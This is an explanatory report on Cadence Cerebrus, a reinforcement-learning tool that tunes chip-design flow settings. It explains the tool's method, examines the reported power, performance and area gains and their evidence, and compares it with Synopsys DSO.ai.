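# Cadence Cerebrus and machine learning for chip design automation

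## What does Cerebrus do, and how does it work?

Cerebrus is a program from Cadence Design Systems, one of the three large suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips, check them and prepare them for manufacture. It automates the choice of settings for the other programs that turn a circuit description into a layout a factory can make. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error in which choices that earn a higher score become more likely. Cerebrus runs the design software many times with different settings, measures the resulting layouts, and uses the results to pick settings for the next runs.

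Engineers decide what the chip computes by settling the architecture and writing the circuit's code before Cerebrus starts. Every layout Cerebrus produces implements that same circuit.

### From RTL to tape-out

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the circuit's storage elements, or registers, on each tick of the clock. RTL contains no geometry, so a sequence of tools and scripts, called the design flow, turns it into a finished layout. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the whole flow. Large chips go through the later part of the flow in blocks, and a team lays out each block as one unit.

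The first step, synthesis, translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of ready-made cells, which usually includes several versions of the same gate. A stronger version can drive more of the circuit but leaks more power. Cadence's synthesis tool is Genus.

The next step is the floorplan, which sets the block's outline and the coarse arrangement of its large components (macros, many of them memories) and power grid. Place and route then positions the cells, often millions of them, and draws the wires between them. In Cadence's flow, Innovus does both steps. The last stage is signoff, where Tempus checks that every signal arrives on time, Voltus checks that the power grid delivers enough voltage everywhere, and Pegasus checks that the layout follows the factory's geometric rules. When the layout passes, the company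 sends it to the factory, which engineers call tape-out.

Layouts that pass signoff can still be poor, so engineers also judge them by power, performance and area (PPA), where performance mostly means clock speed. Suppose the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds and a signal needs 520 to get from one register to the next. That path has a negative slack of 20 picoseconds, and the total over all failing paths shows how far the design is from meeting its clock speed. Stronger gates may fix the slow path, but they use more power and area. Packing the cells more tightly saves area, but packing them too tightly leaves too little room for the wires.

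### Why the settings matter

The same software can produce very different layouts of one circuit, depending on its settings. No known method finds the best answer to synthesis, placement and routing problems in reasonable time, so the tools rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give decent answers. Jung, Kahng and colleagues point out in *METRICS2.1 and Flow Tuning in the IEEE CEDA Robust Design Flow* that nobody knows how far a given answer is from the best one. The settings steer the heuristics, and a setting at one stage changes the input to every later stage.

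Jung and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor core, 6,710 times, varying how densely the cells filled the available area and how much wiring capacity the router assumed on some of the metal layers. Total wire length generally fell as density increased to about 37%, then rose because the router had to take detours. Routing errors also began beyond that point. In all, 634 of the runs failed the manufacturing rules. Packing cells more tightly therefore helps up to a threshold, but an engineer has no obvious way to know that threshold for a new block without running the tools.

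Xie (2022), in *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning*, found that synthesis settings alone could change the power consumption of one benchmark circuit threefold. Agnesina, Chang and Lim (2023), in *Parameter Optimization of VLSI Placement Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count more than 10,000 settings in modern place-and-route tools. They picked 12 Innovus placement settings that even inexperienced designers understand, and those 12 allow about six billion combinations.

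### The loop that Cerebrus automates

Engineers have traditionally tuned chip design tools by hand. They run a tool, check the results for anomalies, change a few settings and run it again. In *Cadence Cerebrus*, a post on Cadence's blog, McLellan (2021) says this is a large part of a designer's work, and that the best designers are skilled partly because they have worked on earlier versions of the same chip. The tools, however, started from scratch on each run, even if 95% of the design was unchanged. Agnesina and colleagues report that, in their experience, tuning and running a commercial placement tool takes longer than creating the first version of the design.

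Cadence released Cerebrus on 22 July 2021 to replace this loop. The company advertised up to ten times the engineering productivity of a manual approach and up to 20% better PPA (Cadence, 2021).

*Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (Chao, 2022), a talk by a Cadence software architect, distinguishes between machine learning inside a design tool and machine learning outside it. Innovus uses the first kind when a trained model helps it predict signal delays more accurately. In the second kind, a learning program treats the whole tool as an environment to experiment on. Cerebrus works this way, controlling the inputs to existing tools that still do the synthesis, placement and routing, some with machine learning of their own. Chao describes this as using processor time instead of engineering time.

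### The search, step by step

The engineer supplies the block's RTL, a working flow, and a goal. The existing flow is the baseline to beat. According to Bleich (2024), in *The Best Way to Learn*, Cerebrus can wrap around a team's own scripts, so nobody has to rebuild the flow first. The engineer also decides what the search may change. *Improving Chip Design Performance and Productivity Using Machine Learning* (Hanchate, 2022), a presentation by another Cadence architect, shows tool options, design constraints and library options among the inputs. Cadence apparently calls the adjustable items "primitives". Its Cerebrus training course teaches engineers to define and adjust them to improve cost functions such as power, performance and area. Teams that want to start quickly can use a default set of constraints.

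Cerebrus then launches a batch of scenarios, which run in parallel on separate machines. Each scenario is a trial run of the flow with one choice of settings, and goes through Genus, Innovus, Tempus and Voltus like any other run. Each tool passes its measurements to the learning engine, so the engine receives information after synthesis and placement as well as at the end. Rod Metcalfe, a Cadence product director, explained in eeNews Europe's *AI tool cuts 3nm chip design times* that the data go into a central database that all the tools can reach.

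Those intermediate measurements matter because the effect of a choice made in synthesis may not be clear until the routed layout reaches signoff, hours or days later. This delay makes reinforcement learning difficult. In an interview for *Cadence uses reinforcement learning to tune flow* (Edwards, 2021), Metcalfe called it "very wasteful" to run the full flow every time and compute the reward only at the end. Cerebrus computes rewards partway through and stops scenarios that are going badly. It can also reuse the early stages of a run and branch from a midpoint. For instance, ten scenarios that differ only in their routing settings could share one synthesis and one placement.

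Stopping a run early can discard good settings, since some look poor halfway through but finish well. Metcalfe acknowledged this to both outlets. The search needs time to get past local minima, which are settings that beat all their near neighbours but are much worse than others further away. Cadence has not published the rule Cerebrus uses to decide when to stop a run, and much of the product's efficiency probably depends on it.

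The engine uses the results to pick the next batch. Hanchate describes this step only briefly, saying that the "probability of success" drives the creation of new scenarios. The cycle repeats until the engine meets the goal or runs out of time. The engineer then has the best layout and the optimized flow, which is the set of choices that produced it.

Kam Kittrell of Cadence told Cutress (2021), in *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML*, that Cerebrus records each iteration and has a replay feature that lets engineers step through the sequence of choices. This addresses a reasonable worry that automated tuning will leave a team with a better layout and no idea why it is better. The replay shows what changed and what followed, but an engineer still has to work out the physical cause.

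### Changing the floorplan

Cerebrus mostly adjusts switches and numbers in scripts, but it can also alter the floorplan. According to Hanchate, it can automatically resize a block's outline in any direction. Resizing leaves the macros in the wrong places, so Cerebrus repositions them with the mixed placer, an Innovus function that places macros and ordinary cells together. The rest of the flow then runs as usual, and the result counts as one more scenario.

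Searching over outlines and tool settings together makes sense because the best settings for a wide, shallow block may be wrong for a square one. In one early project, Cerebrus ran 50 of these combined experiments on a processor core for a 12-nanometre manufacturing process. Metcalfe contrasted this breadth with a Google system of the same period, which used reinforcement learning only to place macros. In Cerebrus, the learning engine proposes the outline and flow settings, and a conventional Cadence tool places the macros.

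### What carries over to the next design

A new project can start from the model trained on an earlier one. Cadence promised in its announcement that Cerebrus would automatically apply what it had learned to future designs. But Cutress reports that the new design should use the same process design kit (the factory's package of rules and models for one manufacturing process) and have a similar structure. Edwards notes that a trained model does not typically carry over to designs with different characteristics. A company can build a library of models, try the most suitable one, and start again from an untrained model if that fails.

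Independent research makes reuse within those limits plausible. *CROP*, a 2025 paper on tuning with language models, cites earlier work in which the most important settings correlated strongly between similar designs. Agnesina and colleagues went further and trained a model to handle unseen circuits, using a numerical description of each netlist. In a single placement run, it produced wiring up to 11% shorter than a human engineer's and up to 2.5% shorter than an existing automatic tuner's, even though both had used many more runs. However, they measured only estimated wire length after placement, not timing or power at signoff.

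Customers' ownership of their trained models also limits how widely the learning is shared. Metcalfe told Edwards that customers train the model from scratch on their own blocks and keep it as part of their intellectual property. There are exceptions, such as Imagination Technologies, which licenses graphics processor designs to other chip companies and can offer them models already trained on those designs, according to a Cadence white paper.

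### Flow tuning as a mathematical problem

Cadence has not published the Cerebrus algorithm in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The formulation below comes from the open literature on the general problem, flow tuning.

Let x be a list of settings. Running the flow with x gives a layout with clock period T(x), power P(x) and area A(x), and the baseline settings x₀ give T₀, P₀ and A₀. A weighted cost puts the three results into one number:

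J(x) = a·T(x)/T₀ + b·P(x)/P₀ + c·A(x)/A₀

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, so the baseline has J = 1 and any lower value is an improvement. The task is to find the x with the lowest J within a fixed number of runs. Xie states the problem with such a limit, which makes it hard because J has no usable formula and the only way to learn its value at x is to do a run.

For reinforcement learning, the reward at each step can be the decrease in the objective J, r = J(old x) − J(new x). Over a sequence of steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to J(x₀) minus the final J, which is the improvement over the baseline. Agnesina and colleagues, whose system also runs Innovus, instead use the negative of the wire length as the reward. In their version, the state is the netlist's description plus the current values of the 12 settings, and an action changes some of those values.

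Which layout counts as better depends on the weights. In an invented example, layout A has a 4% shorter clock period than the baseline and uses 3% more power, while layout B has the same clock period as the baseline, 5% less power and 2% less area. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for period, power and area, A scores 0.989 and B scores 0.981, so B wins because lower is better. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 0.978 and B scores 0.988, so A wins. The right weights depend on the product, so learning can't determine them. In AutoTuner, a free flow tuner, the user sets one coefficient each for performance, power and area, according to OpenROAD's *Instructions for AutoTuner with Ray*. Antmicro's *Multi objective optimization for AutoTuner in OpenROAD* (2026) describes such a weighted sum as a "handcrafted formula". The alternative is to collect every layout that no other layout beats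 on all counts and let an engineer choose among them.

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to search. AutoTuner offers Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of J and updates it after each run, and evolutionary methods, which mutate and recombine good settings. Early stopping could help any of these methods, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of Cerebrus's performance comes from the learning method and how much from the rest of the system.

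Cadence's training material covers primitives, cost functions and run goals, which correspond roughly to x, J and the target in the formulation. Hanchate's diagram shows an agent that takes in goals and constraints and produces "winning policies". Neither source explains how the reward is defined, how the agent represents a design, or how the model is updated. A Cadence patent by Roberto, Mitra and colleagues (2023), *System and method for autonomous printed circuit board design*, does not supply these details for Cerebrus because it concerns circuit boards, not chip layout.

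### What a search costs

For example, a search of 200 scenarios, run 20 at a time with 16 processor cores each, would occupy 320 cores and take ten rounds. If each run took a day, which is within the range of hours to days that Agnesina and colleagues give for such evaluations, the search would last ten days and use 76,800 core-hours. Stopping half the scenarios at their halfway point would reduce the total by a quarter, to 57,600.

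Cadence's own figures are close to this. Metcalfe spoke of 20 machines with 320 cores for a 5-nanometre design, and the white paper gives 10 to 20 parallel scenarios in each iteration and nearly 300 cores for a typical block. Cutress reports that Cerebrus needs 50 to 200 iterations when it starts from an untrained model. "Iteration" here seems much more likely to mean one scenario than a whole round of them, which is how the white paper uses the word. At one round a day, 200 rounds would take 200 days, while 200 scenarios make the ten-day search above. This reading also fits a 5-nanometre processor project in Hanchate's presentation, where 30 parallel jobs over ten days allowed at most 300 day-long runs.

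Two hundred runs is a small number for this kind of search. *ORFS-agent* (2025), a study of design agents built on language models, gave AutoTuner 375 runs to tune 4 settings and 1,000 runs to tune 12. Agnesina's 12 placement settings have six billion combinations, of which 200 runs would sample about one in 30 million, and Cerebrus has to tune the whole flow. A search that small can succeed only from a sensible starting point, so the results must still depend heavily on the quality of the baseline flow and the engineer's choice of what to vary.

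The cost also multiplies with the number of blocks. When Imagination tried Cerebrus on three blocks of a graphics processor, the searches used up to 960 processors at once. According to the white paper, a machine may need 250 gigabytes of memory or more. Start-ups and mid-sized design firms rarely own that much hardware, so Cadence also rents out Cerebrus as a cloud service. Parallel runs also need software licences, which Cadence sells.

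## What gains have users reported, and how strong is the evidence?

When Cadence launched Cerebrus, it claimed up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better PPA. These figures describe the best results, so a design team can't use them to predict the gain on a typical block or how often the search will find nothing useful. The 20% is also ambiguous because PPA covers power, performance and area. It might mean 20% lower power with the same speed and area, or an improvement of about 7% in all three.

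Individual cases are more informative, since most include a design and some numbers. Nearly all come from Cadence or from customers quoted in its publicity.

### The two launch cases

The best-known case is the 5-nanometre mobile processor. Hanchate reports that one engineer using Cerebrus reached 3.5 GHz in ten days, 420 MHz (14%) above the baseline. Leakage, the power a circuit draws even when nothing switches, fell by 26 milliwatts (7%). Total power fell by 62 milliwatts (3%), and density improved by 5%.

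Hanchate does not list the baseline's own speed and power, but simple arithmetic recovers them:

- Baseline clock speed: 3.5 − 0.42 = 3.08 GHz
- Baseline power: 62 mW ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2.07 W
- Change in performance per watt: (3.5 ÷ 3.08) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.17

The new layout therefore runs about 17% more clock cycles per unit of energy. Cutress also inferred that the chip or core uses about 2 watts.

The 17% gain in performance per watt is correct only if Cadence measured each layout's power at that layout's own top clock speed. Switching power normally rises in proportion to clock speed, so the new layout would have to use about 14% less switching energy per clock cycle, excluding leakage. That is a large saving from a new layout of the same circuit, though the baseline may have left plenty of room for improvement. Cadence may instead have compared the two layouts at the same clock speed, in which case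 the gain is nearer 3%.

McLellan's launch-day post on Cadence's own blog misreports the changes as final values, with performance rising "to 420MHz" and leakage falling to 26 milliwatts. It is also unclear how much manual work Cerebrus was compared with. Hanchate contrasts one engineer and ten days with "many engineers" and "many months". McLellan writes that extensive manual development had already taken place, while Cutress describes the manual timeline as a prediction. If Cutress is right, nobody measured the manual side of the productivity comparison.

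The other launch case is the 12-nanometre processor core with the 50 combined floorplan and flow experiments. The customer wanted it to run at 2 GHz. The search made the core 200 MHz faster and cut leakage by 17% and "total failing timing" by 83%. If the core reached exactly 2 GHz, the baseline was 1.8 GHz and the gain was 11%.

Sources disagree about what the 83% refers to. McLellan takes it as the number of failing paths and Cutress as wire delay, while a reader commenting on Cutress's article suggested total negative slack, which fits Hanchate's wording best. The difference matters because a new layout can reduce total negative slack without fixing any path. If ten paths each miss their deadline by 20 picoseconds and the new layout cuts every miss to 3, total negative slack falls by 85%, but all ten paths still fail. If the 83% refers to either failing paths or total negative slack, some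 failures remained, so the core still needed work before signoff.

### What customers report

Renesas and Samsung Foundry, Samsung's contract chipmaking business, gave the first customer statements in 2021. Cadence (2022) added a result from MediaTek and a second one from Renesas. The Imagination figures come from Cadence's white paper on the cloud version of Cerebrus.

| Customer | Design | Baseline | Reported change |
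|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas, 2021 | Not named | Not described | Performance up more than 10% |
| Samsung Foundry, 2021 | Some of its most critical blocks | "Many months of manual effort" | Power down more than 8% in a few days |
| Samsung Foundry, 2021 | Power grid sizing in the floorplan | Not described | Final timing more than 50% better |
| MediaTek, 2022 | One block of a larger chip | Not described | Die area down 5%, power down more than 6% |
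| Renesas, 2022 | Processor on an advanced process | Not described | Total negative slack 75% better |
| Imagination | Three 5-nanometre graphics blocks | Its own reference flow | Leakage down 5%, 14% and 50%; area down 3%, 8% and 3.5% |

Renesas also reported lower leakage on a microcontroller but gave no figure. Most rows have no usable baseline, so a 75% improvement in total negative slack could mean that Cerebrus fixed serious timing problems in a difficult design, or that it made routine fixes to an early draft.

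Imagination's case is better documented. Its three blocks ranged from 500,000 to 4.3 million cells, and the baseline was the reference flow that Imagination gives customers. Cerebrus had to meet the timing target before reducing power and area, and it met the target on all three blocks. The leakage savings differ by a factor of ten within one product family, so quoting only the 50% would badly misrepresent the other two blocks. Leakage was also only about 18% of total power in the 5-nanometre mobile processor, and at that share the three savings would cut total power by roughly 1%, 2.5% and 9%.

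In defence of Samsung's 50% timing gain, McLellan remarked that people who get that much "weren't trying very hard to begin with". Samsung was using Cerebrus to assess how features of a new manufacturing process would affect finished chips, which involves trying many alternatives with little effort on each. Cerebrus is useful there because it saves a team from tuning every alternative by hand. But the 50% gain doesn't show how much Cerebrus would improve a block that experienced engineers have already tuned.

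### The most detailed case

STMicroelectronics has disclosed much more about its test. *ST's Experience with Cadence Cerebrus* (McLellan, 2023) summarizes a talk that Olivier Uliana of STMicroelectronics gave at a Cadence conference. The design was a processor core for a high-end microcontroller, with 580,000 cells and 28 macros. Cerebrus explored 243 scenarios over 16 days, while one manual run of the flow took three days. Cerebrus ran at most 16 jobs at once, with 16 processors per job, and needed twenty times the usual disk space.

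Compared with the manual run, the best overall layout had a 1% higher clock speed, 22% less leakage and 3.5% less area. By changing the weights in the cost function, STMicroelectronics could then get up to 6% more speed or up to 20% less area, at the expense of other goals. The 6% speed, 20% area and 22% leakage gains therefore can't be combined in one chip.

The figures also give a rough check on early stopping. Sixteen slots over 16 days make 256 slot-days, or just over one day for each of the 243 scenarios, compared with three days for a full manual run. Cerebrus probably saved time by abandoning weak scenarios and reusing early stages, though the manual run may have taken longer only because it had fewer processors.

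STMicroelectronics also tested replay, in which Cerebrus applies the best scenario's choices to a similar version of the design without another search. Leakage fell by 21%, almost as much as in the full search, and total power fell by 7%, but the area saving shrank from 3.5% to 0.5%. The test is good evidence for reuse on successive versions of one block, which are common in chip design, but much weaker evidence for reuse on a different block.

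### From single blocks to whole chips

Cadence reported in its white paper that Cerebrus had been used in more than 300 tape-outs by 2024. In May 2025 the company released Cerebrus AI Studio, which uses software agents to manage the implementation of many blocks at once. It is meant to let one engineer handle several blocks, whereas several engineers used to work on each block. Cadence's *Transforming Chip Design with Agentic AI* (2025) claims that AI Studio gets a whole chip to market five times faster.

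That claim is hard to believe as written. Time to market includes writing and verifying the RTL and manufacturing the chip, and faster layout doesn't shorten any of these steps. If layout took six months of a two-year project, making it five times faster would save less than five months. A month later, Kobayashi (2025), in *Transforming Chip Design with Cadence Cerebrus AI Studio*, put the speed-up at five to ten times and applied it to chip design, without citing a new measurement.

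Early users gave few details about their gains. Samsung's research centre in Austin, Texas, said a few engineers could optimize multiple blocks and reported a fourfold overall productivity gain, but did not explain how it measured productivity. Samsung's Indian research centre reported 8% to 11% better power, performance and area on large parts of chips, without giving separate figures for each. STMicroelectronics praised the product's shared dashboard and model management but gave no figures.

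By February 2026, Cadence was citing more than 1,000 tape-outs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack ‘Super Agent’ system for chip design and verification* (2026), this total covers Cadence's optimization and assistant products together, so comparing it with the earlier figure of 300 doesn't show how fast Cerebrus itself has spread.

Hundreds of tape-outs still suggest that design teams find the tool worth its price and trust its layouts, since a faulty chip can cost a company millions of dollars. But the count doesn't show how much Cerebrus improved each chip, because it would include one on which the tool tuned a single minor block for a 1% gain.

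### What the comparisons leave out

Cadence chooses which cases to publish, and it has published no failures. None of the cases above includes measurements on finished chips, so the design tools appear to have calculated the reported gains from the layout.

Comparisons can also mislead because Cerebrus reports the best of many runs, while the baseline is often a single run or a single flow. The best of 200 attempts will usually beat one attempt, even if the search learns nothing from earlier runs. In *CROP*, a purely random search over placement settings found a layout using 135.5 milliwatts after five runs and one using 133.4 after 75, a 1.5% reduction that came only from more tries.

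No published Cerebrus case includes a fair comparison, in which every method gets the same starting flow and computing budget. In the STMicroelectronics case, the 16 slots could have held about 85 complete three-day runs. Comparing Cerebrus's result with the best that an engineer, a random search or a Bayesian optimizer could achieve in those runs would have shown how much its learning contributed.

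Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, raised a related objection in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023). He described Cerebrus and Synopsys's DSO.ai as slow tools that "need massive compute" and are "still black-boxed". He was introducing NVIDIA's alternative, AutoDMP, which uses Bayesian optimization to tune a fast placement program that runs on graphics processors. He was talking specifically about placing macros, and he offered no measurements of Cerebrus.

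Cadence's own figures nevertheless confirm the complaint about heavy computing use. At full use, the STMicroelectronics search would have consumed about 98,000 processor-hours. Cadence says early stopping and model reuse reduce the computing needed, and the STMicroelectronics data support both claims to some extent. The 16-day search was slow compared with a single three-day run but fast compared with months of manual tuning.

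"Black-boxed" can mean that engineers can't see what the search did, and Cerebrus's step-by-step replay is a reasonable answer to that. It can also mean that the search learns from results without using knowledge of how the circuit works, so it has to start afresh on each new kind of design. Replay doesn't solve that problem, and model reuse helps only between similar designs.

### Open experiments on the same kind of search

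No independent group appears to have published a test of Cerebrus itself. The closest substitutes are academic experiments with public designs, settings and run counts. They can show whether reinforcement learning is a good search method, but not how well Cadence has implemented it.

The most favourable results come from a Georgia Institute of Technology group working with NVIDIA. *FastTuner* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reinforcement learning tuner, and *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Physical Design Parameter Tuning* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work. The group tuned 23 settings of a Synopsys place-and-route tool on seven 28-nanometre designs of 13,000 to 212,000 cells.

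They first ran the real tool 500 times on each design, 3,500 runs in all, and trained a small neural network to predict the final power and timing. The learning agent then chose the settings one after another and received the predicted result as its reward. A prediction takes seconds while a real run takes hours, so the agent could practise quickly. They checked its answer with one real run at the end.

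Hsiao and colleagues report up to 12% less power and 79% less total negative slack than with the tool's automatic settings. Compared with Bayesian optimization, their agent cut power by 0.5% to 6%, depending on the design, and total negative slack by 11% to 57%. They trained the agent separately for each goal, so the power and timing gains come from different layouts.

The two methods also had unequal computing budgets. Bayesian optimization had 30 to 50 real runs per design. The learning agent needed only one at the end, but it relied on a predictor trained with 500 runs per design. Hsiao and colleagues reply that those runs can be done in parallel and that later designs can benefit from them. Parallel runs do reduce elapsed time, but the total computing is still unequal.

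Two of their smaller results are more informative. They also trained the agent on an encryption circuit, using the real tool and no predictor. After 30 training rounds and 60 hours, it reached about 6% lower power than Bayesian optimization did with 45 runs. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can outperform Bayesian optimization on a small compute budget, though it comes from only one circuit. In the other test, they trained the agent on four designs and applied it to three new ones with no further training. The resulting designs used 0.5% to 1.8% more power than those from Bayesian optimization, which had 35 to 50 runs on each design. Nearly matching Bayesian optimization in a single attempt is an advantage for a company that lays out many similar blocks.

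Which reinforcement learning algorithm they used hardly mattered. Four standard algorithms finished within about 0.5% of one another on power.

*CROP* suggests that the search method may matter little in some cases. Its test design was a 5-nanometre processor core with 111,000 cells and 31 adjustable settings. After 75 runs, Bayesian optimization reached 133.2 milliwatts and random search 133.4, a difference of 0.2%. A search that started with the best settings from a similar older core reached 120 milliwatts. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, but the result fits Cadence's emphasis on reusing models, because starting from a related design's settings reduced power far more than changing the search method did. The power figures are early estimates, and the lowest-power layout had worse timing than some of the others.

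The amount of computation needed to learn from scratch remains a general weakness. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that training agents for circuit synthesis still takes a lot of computation because they learn little from each trial.

Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect*, compared two reinforcement learning methods with an experienced engineer on eight designs. Each had to repair and improve layouts after routing, for example by swapping gates for stronger ones, which is a narrower task than tuning a whole flow. The learning methods each had 50 rounds of ten steps, and the engineer had ten rounds of ten steps. Total negative slack averaged 370 nanoseconds at the start. The engineer reduced the average to 1.9 nanoseconds, one learning method to 40 and the other to 196.

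The 196 is misleading, however, because it comes almost entirely from one design, on which that method removed only about a quarter of the slack while the engineer removed all of it. On the other seven designs the same method, which used five times as many steps, did slightly better than the engineer, leaving an average of 1.5 nanoseconds of slack to the engineer's 2.2. A vendor choosing examples for a presentation could have left out the design on which the method failed badly.

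## How does Cerebrus compare with Synopsys DSO.ai?

The closest rival to Cerebrus is DSO.ai, short for Design Space Optimization AI. Synopsys, the largest EDA supplier, announced it on 11 March 2020 (Synopsys, 2020), 16 months before Cadence released Cerebrus. DSO.ai does the same job as Cerebrus and also uses reinforcement learning, but it runs Synopsys's own design tools.

The idea for DSO.ai came from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023), a team of eight built a working version in under six months, and the company deliberately recruited reinforcement learning specialists from outside chip design.

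### How DSO.ai works

DSO.ai controls two Synopsys programs: Fusion Compiler, which combines synthesis with place and route, and IC Compiler II, which only does place and route. A slide presentation by a Synopsys architect, *DSO.ai* (Verma, 2024), describes the learning loop more concretely than Cadence has for Cerebrus. In Verma's example, the state is a synthesized netlist, the action is to run placement with particular options, and the next state is the placed netlist. The agent then receives an intermediate reward based on a measure such as congestion, which is how crowded the wires are.

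Each run also sends its congestion maps, slowest timing paths and cell coordinates to a central model, which can let the run continue, change it, stop it, or fork it into several runs. Cerebrus also saves compute by stopping runs early and branching from a midpoint. Verma does not give the stopping rule or the learning algorithm, so nobody outside Synopsys could reproduce DSO.ai either.

### What Synopsys and its customers report

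Samsung, the first customer to give numbers, said DSO.ai had beaten its previous results in as few as three days on a task that usually takes several experts more than a month. A year later, *Using AI to Build Better Processors* (Cutress, 2021) reported Synopsys's figures of 86% less time and up to 80% fewer resources for four Samsung projects. An 86% cut would shorten a 30-day job to about four days, which agrees with Samsung's account.

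Synopsys also showed Cutress a chart of one search. Starting from an untrained model, DSO.ai produced more than 100 layouts in 24 hours, and the best beat what engineers had achieved after several months. A model trained beforehand did slightly better. This suggests that most of the gain came from the search, though Synopsys chose the design.

By February 2023, customers had taped out 100 chips with DSO.ai. Synopsys (2023) reported more than threefold productivity gains and up to 25% lower total power. The memory maker SK hynix reduced cell area by 15% in one project, but the die shrank by only 5%. Cells cover only part of a die, and die size determines how many chips fit on a wafer.

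Verma puts the total above 400 tape-outs by 2024. The individual cases in the same slides show much smaller gains than the 25% headline figure. Total power fell by 3% on a 5-nanometre design for high-performance computing and by 5% on an Intel Xeon design.

### Comparing the products

| | Cerebrus | DSO.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Tools it runs | Genus, Innovus, Tempus, Voltus | Fusion Compiler, IC Compiler II |
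| What the search can change | Tool options, constraints, library options, block outline | Tool options, flow steps, constraints, hierarchy, library and process choices |
| Reuse of learning | Trained models for similar designs; replay | Warm start for revised designs; replay; search biased by relevant earlier designs |
| Computing | Customer's machines or Cadence's cloud service | Customer's machines or Microsoft Azure |
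| Best-case claims | 10 times the productivity, 20% better PPA | 3 times the productivity (10 times in Verma's slides), 25% lower power |
| Named users | Renesas, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, MediaTek, Imagination | Renesas, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, SK hynix, Intel |

The tools differ most clearly in their inputs. Verma shows DSO.ai comparing transistor types and metal layer arrangements early in a project, which requires regenerating the library files that describe them. Samsung also used Cerebrus to assess features of a new process, so this difference may be smaller in practice.

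Cerebrus and DSO.ai both started as tools for single blocks. Stelios Diamantidis of Synopsys told SemiWiki in 2023 that whole chips were not yet a target, and pointed out that a small gain on one block adds up when a graphics processor or network switch contains many copies of it. Cadence now sells Cerebrus AI Studio for work on many blocks at once. However, Verma's slides already include a case in which one engineer used DSO.ai on ten blocks and cut total power by 9%.

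### Why the published figures cannot rank them

Each product tunes its own vendor's tools, so a percentage gain depends on how good those tools were before tuning. Suppose one vendor's flow produces a layout that uses 100 milliwatts, and its tuner reduces that to 90, a 10% gain. If the other vendor's flow starts at 92 milliwatts and its tuner reduces that to 87.4, the gain is only 5%, but the resulting chip uses less power than the first vendor's.

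The baselines also differ. Some cases compare the tuner with months of expert work, others with an unexplained starting point. Run counts aren't a useful comparison either, because the time per run depends on the size of the block and the number of machines. DSO.ai produced 100 layouts in a day, for example, while 243 scenarios took 16 days at STMicroelectronics.

Tape-out counts are also a poor basis for comparison, as they can include chips with only one tuned block. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) lists 180 tape-outs for Cerebrus in the first quarter of 2023, when Synopsys was announcing its first 100. It also attributes more than 1,000 tape-outs by early 2025 to Cerebrus alone, but Cadence counts that total across several products.

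A fair test would lay out the same RTL for the same manufacturing process in each vendor's flow, with and without its tuner, using equal computing resources. Comparing the four results would separate the effect of the tuner from that of the underlying tools. Samsung, Renesas and STMicroelectronics could probably run this test, since all three have used both products. Renesas adopted DSO.ai for automotive chips in April 2021, according to Synopsys (2021), and endorsed Cerebrus three months later.

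Customers have reasons to keep such results private. Licences for commercial EDA software have commonly barred users from publishing benchmarks without the vendor's consent, and a company's best settings are valuable to its competitors. Synopsys' *Using AI to Accelerate Chip Design* calls even the easier comparison, between a tuned flow and an expert engineer, "challenging". DeepChip, a website where chip engineers review design tools, would be a natural place for a user comparison, but its recent coverage of the vendors' AI products is about how well they work with other companies' software.

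### Why customers rarely choose between them

A design team usually chooses the tuner that works with the tools it already has. Changing the synthesis tool means rerunning place and route, signoff and physical verification, and the team's scripts and habits also depend on the old tool. Large customers also buy most of their software in multi-year bundles, which makes it hard to tell what any one tool costs. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that vendors keep at least 95% of their core-tool customers each year. They also say that many customers evaluate a rival's tools just to get a discount of 15% to 25% from their current supplier.

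Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold more than 85% of the EDA market, with combined revenue of about $16 billion in 2025. Place and route is the only major category where shares have moved much in the past decade. Cadence's Innovus gained 10 to 15 percentage points between 2015 and 2020, until Synopsys's Fusion Compiler halted the shift. Cerebrus was released after those gains, so it can't explain them.

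Flow tuners also earn money for their vendors because every trial run uses tokens, which many customers now buy as a pool that any tool can draw on. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can multiply a project's token use three to five times. The vendor therefore earns more when a search takes more runs, although the customer wants it to find a good layout in few.

It is still unclear how closed these systems will become. At a 2025 panel published in DeepChip's *Real Intent speeds up EDA algorithm while CDNS/SNPS/MENT formal goes AI* (2026), the moderator accused Cadence and Synopsys of building AI "prisons" that shut out smaller suppliers. Cadence's representative replied that the company was already working with one such supplier, and Synopsys's representative said outside tools could join if a customer needed them.

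Access also depends on US export policy, which affects the two vendors in much the same way. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of chip design software to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July. Limits on particular Chinese companies remain. Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding its newly acquired Ansys business, fell 22% in fiscal 2025, and its managers said "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives", usually from Chinese suppliers. Other sales to China continue, and Cadence expected the country to provide 12% to 13% of its revenue in 2026.

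### From flow tuners to design agents

Since early 2026, the two companies have competed mainly over design agents, which are systems built on large language models that plan design work and run EDA tools. In February, Cadence launched ChipStack, which writes and checks RTL, something Cerebrus does not do. Cadence says the chip company Tenstorrent cut verification time by up to a factor of four in a three-month trial of ChipStack on three blocks.

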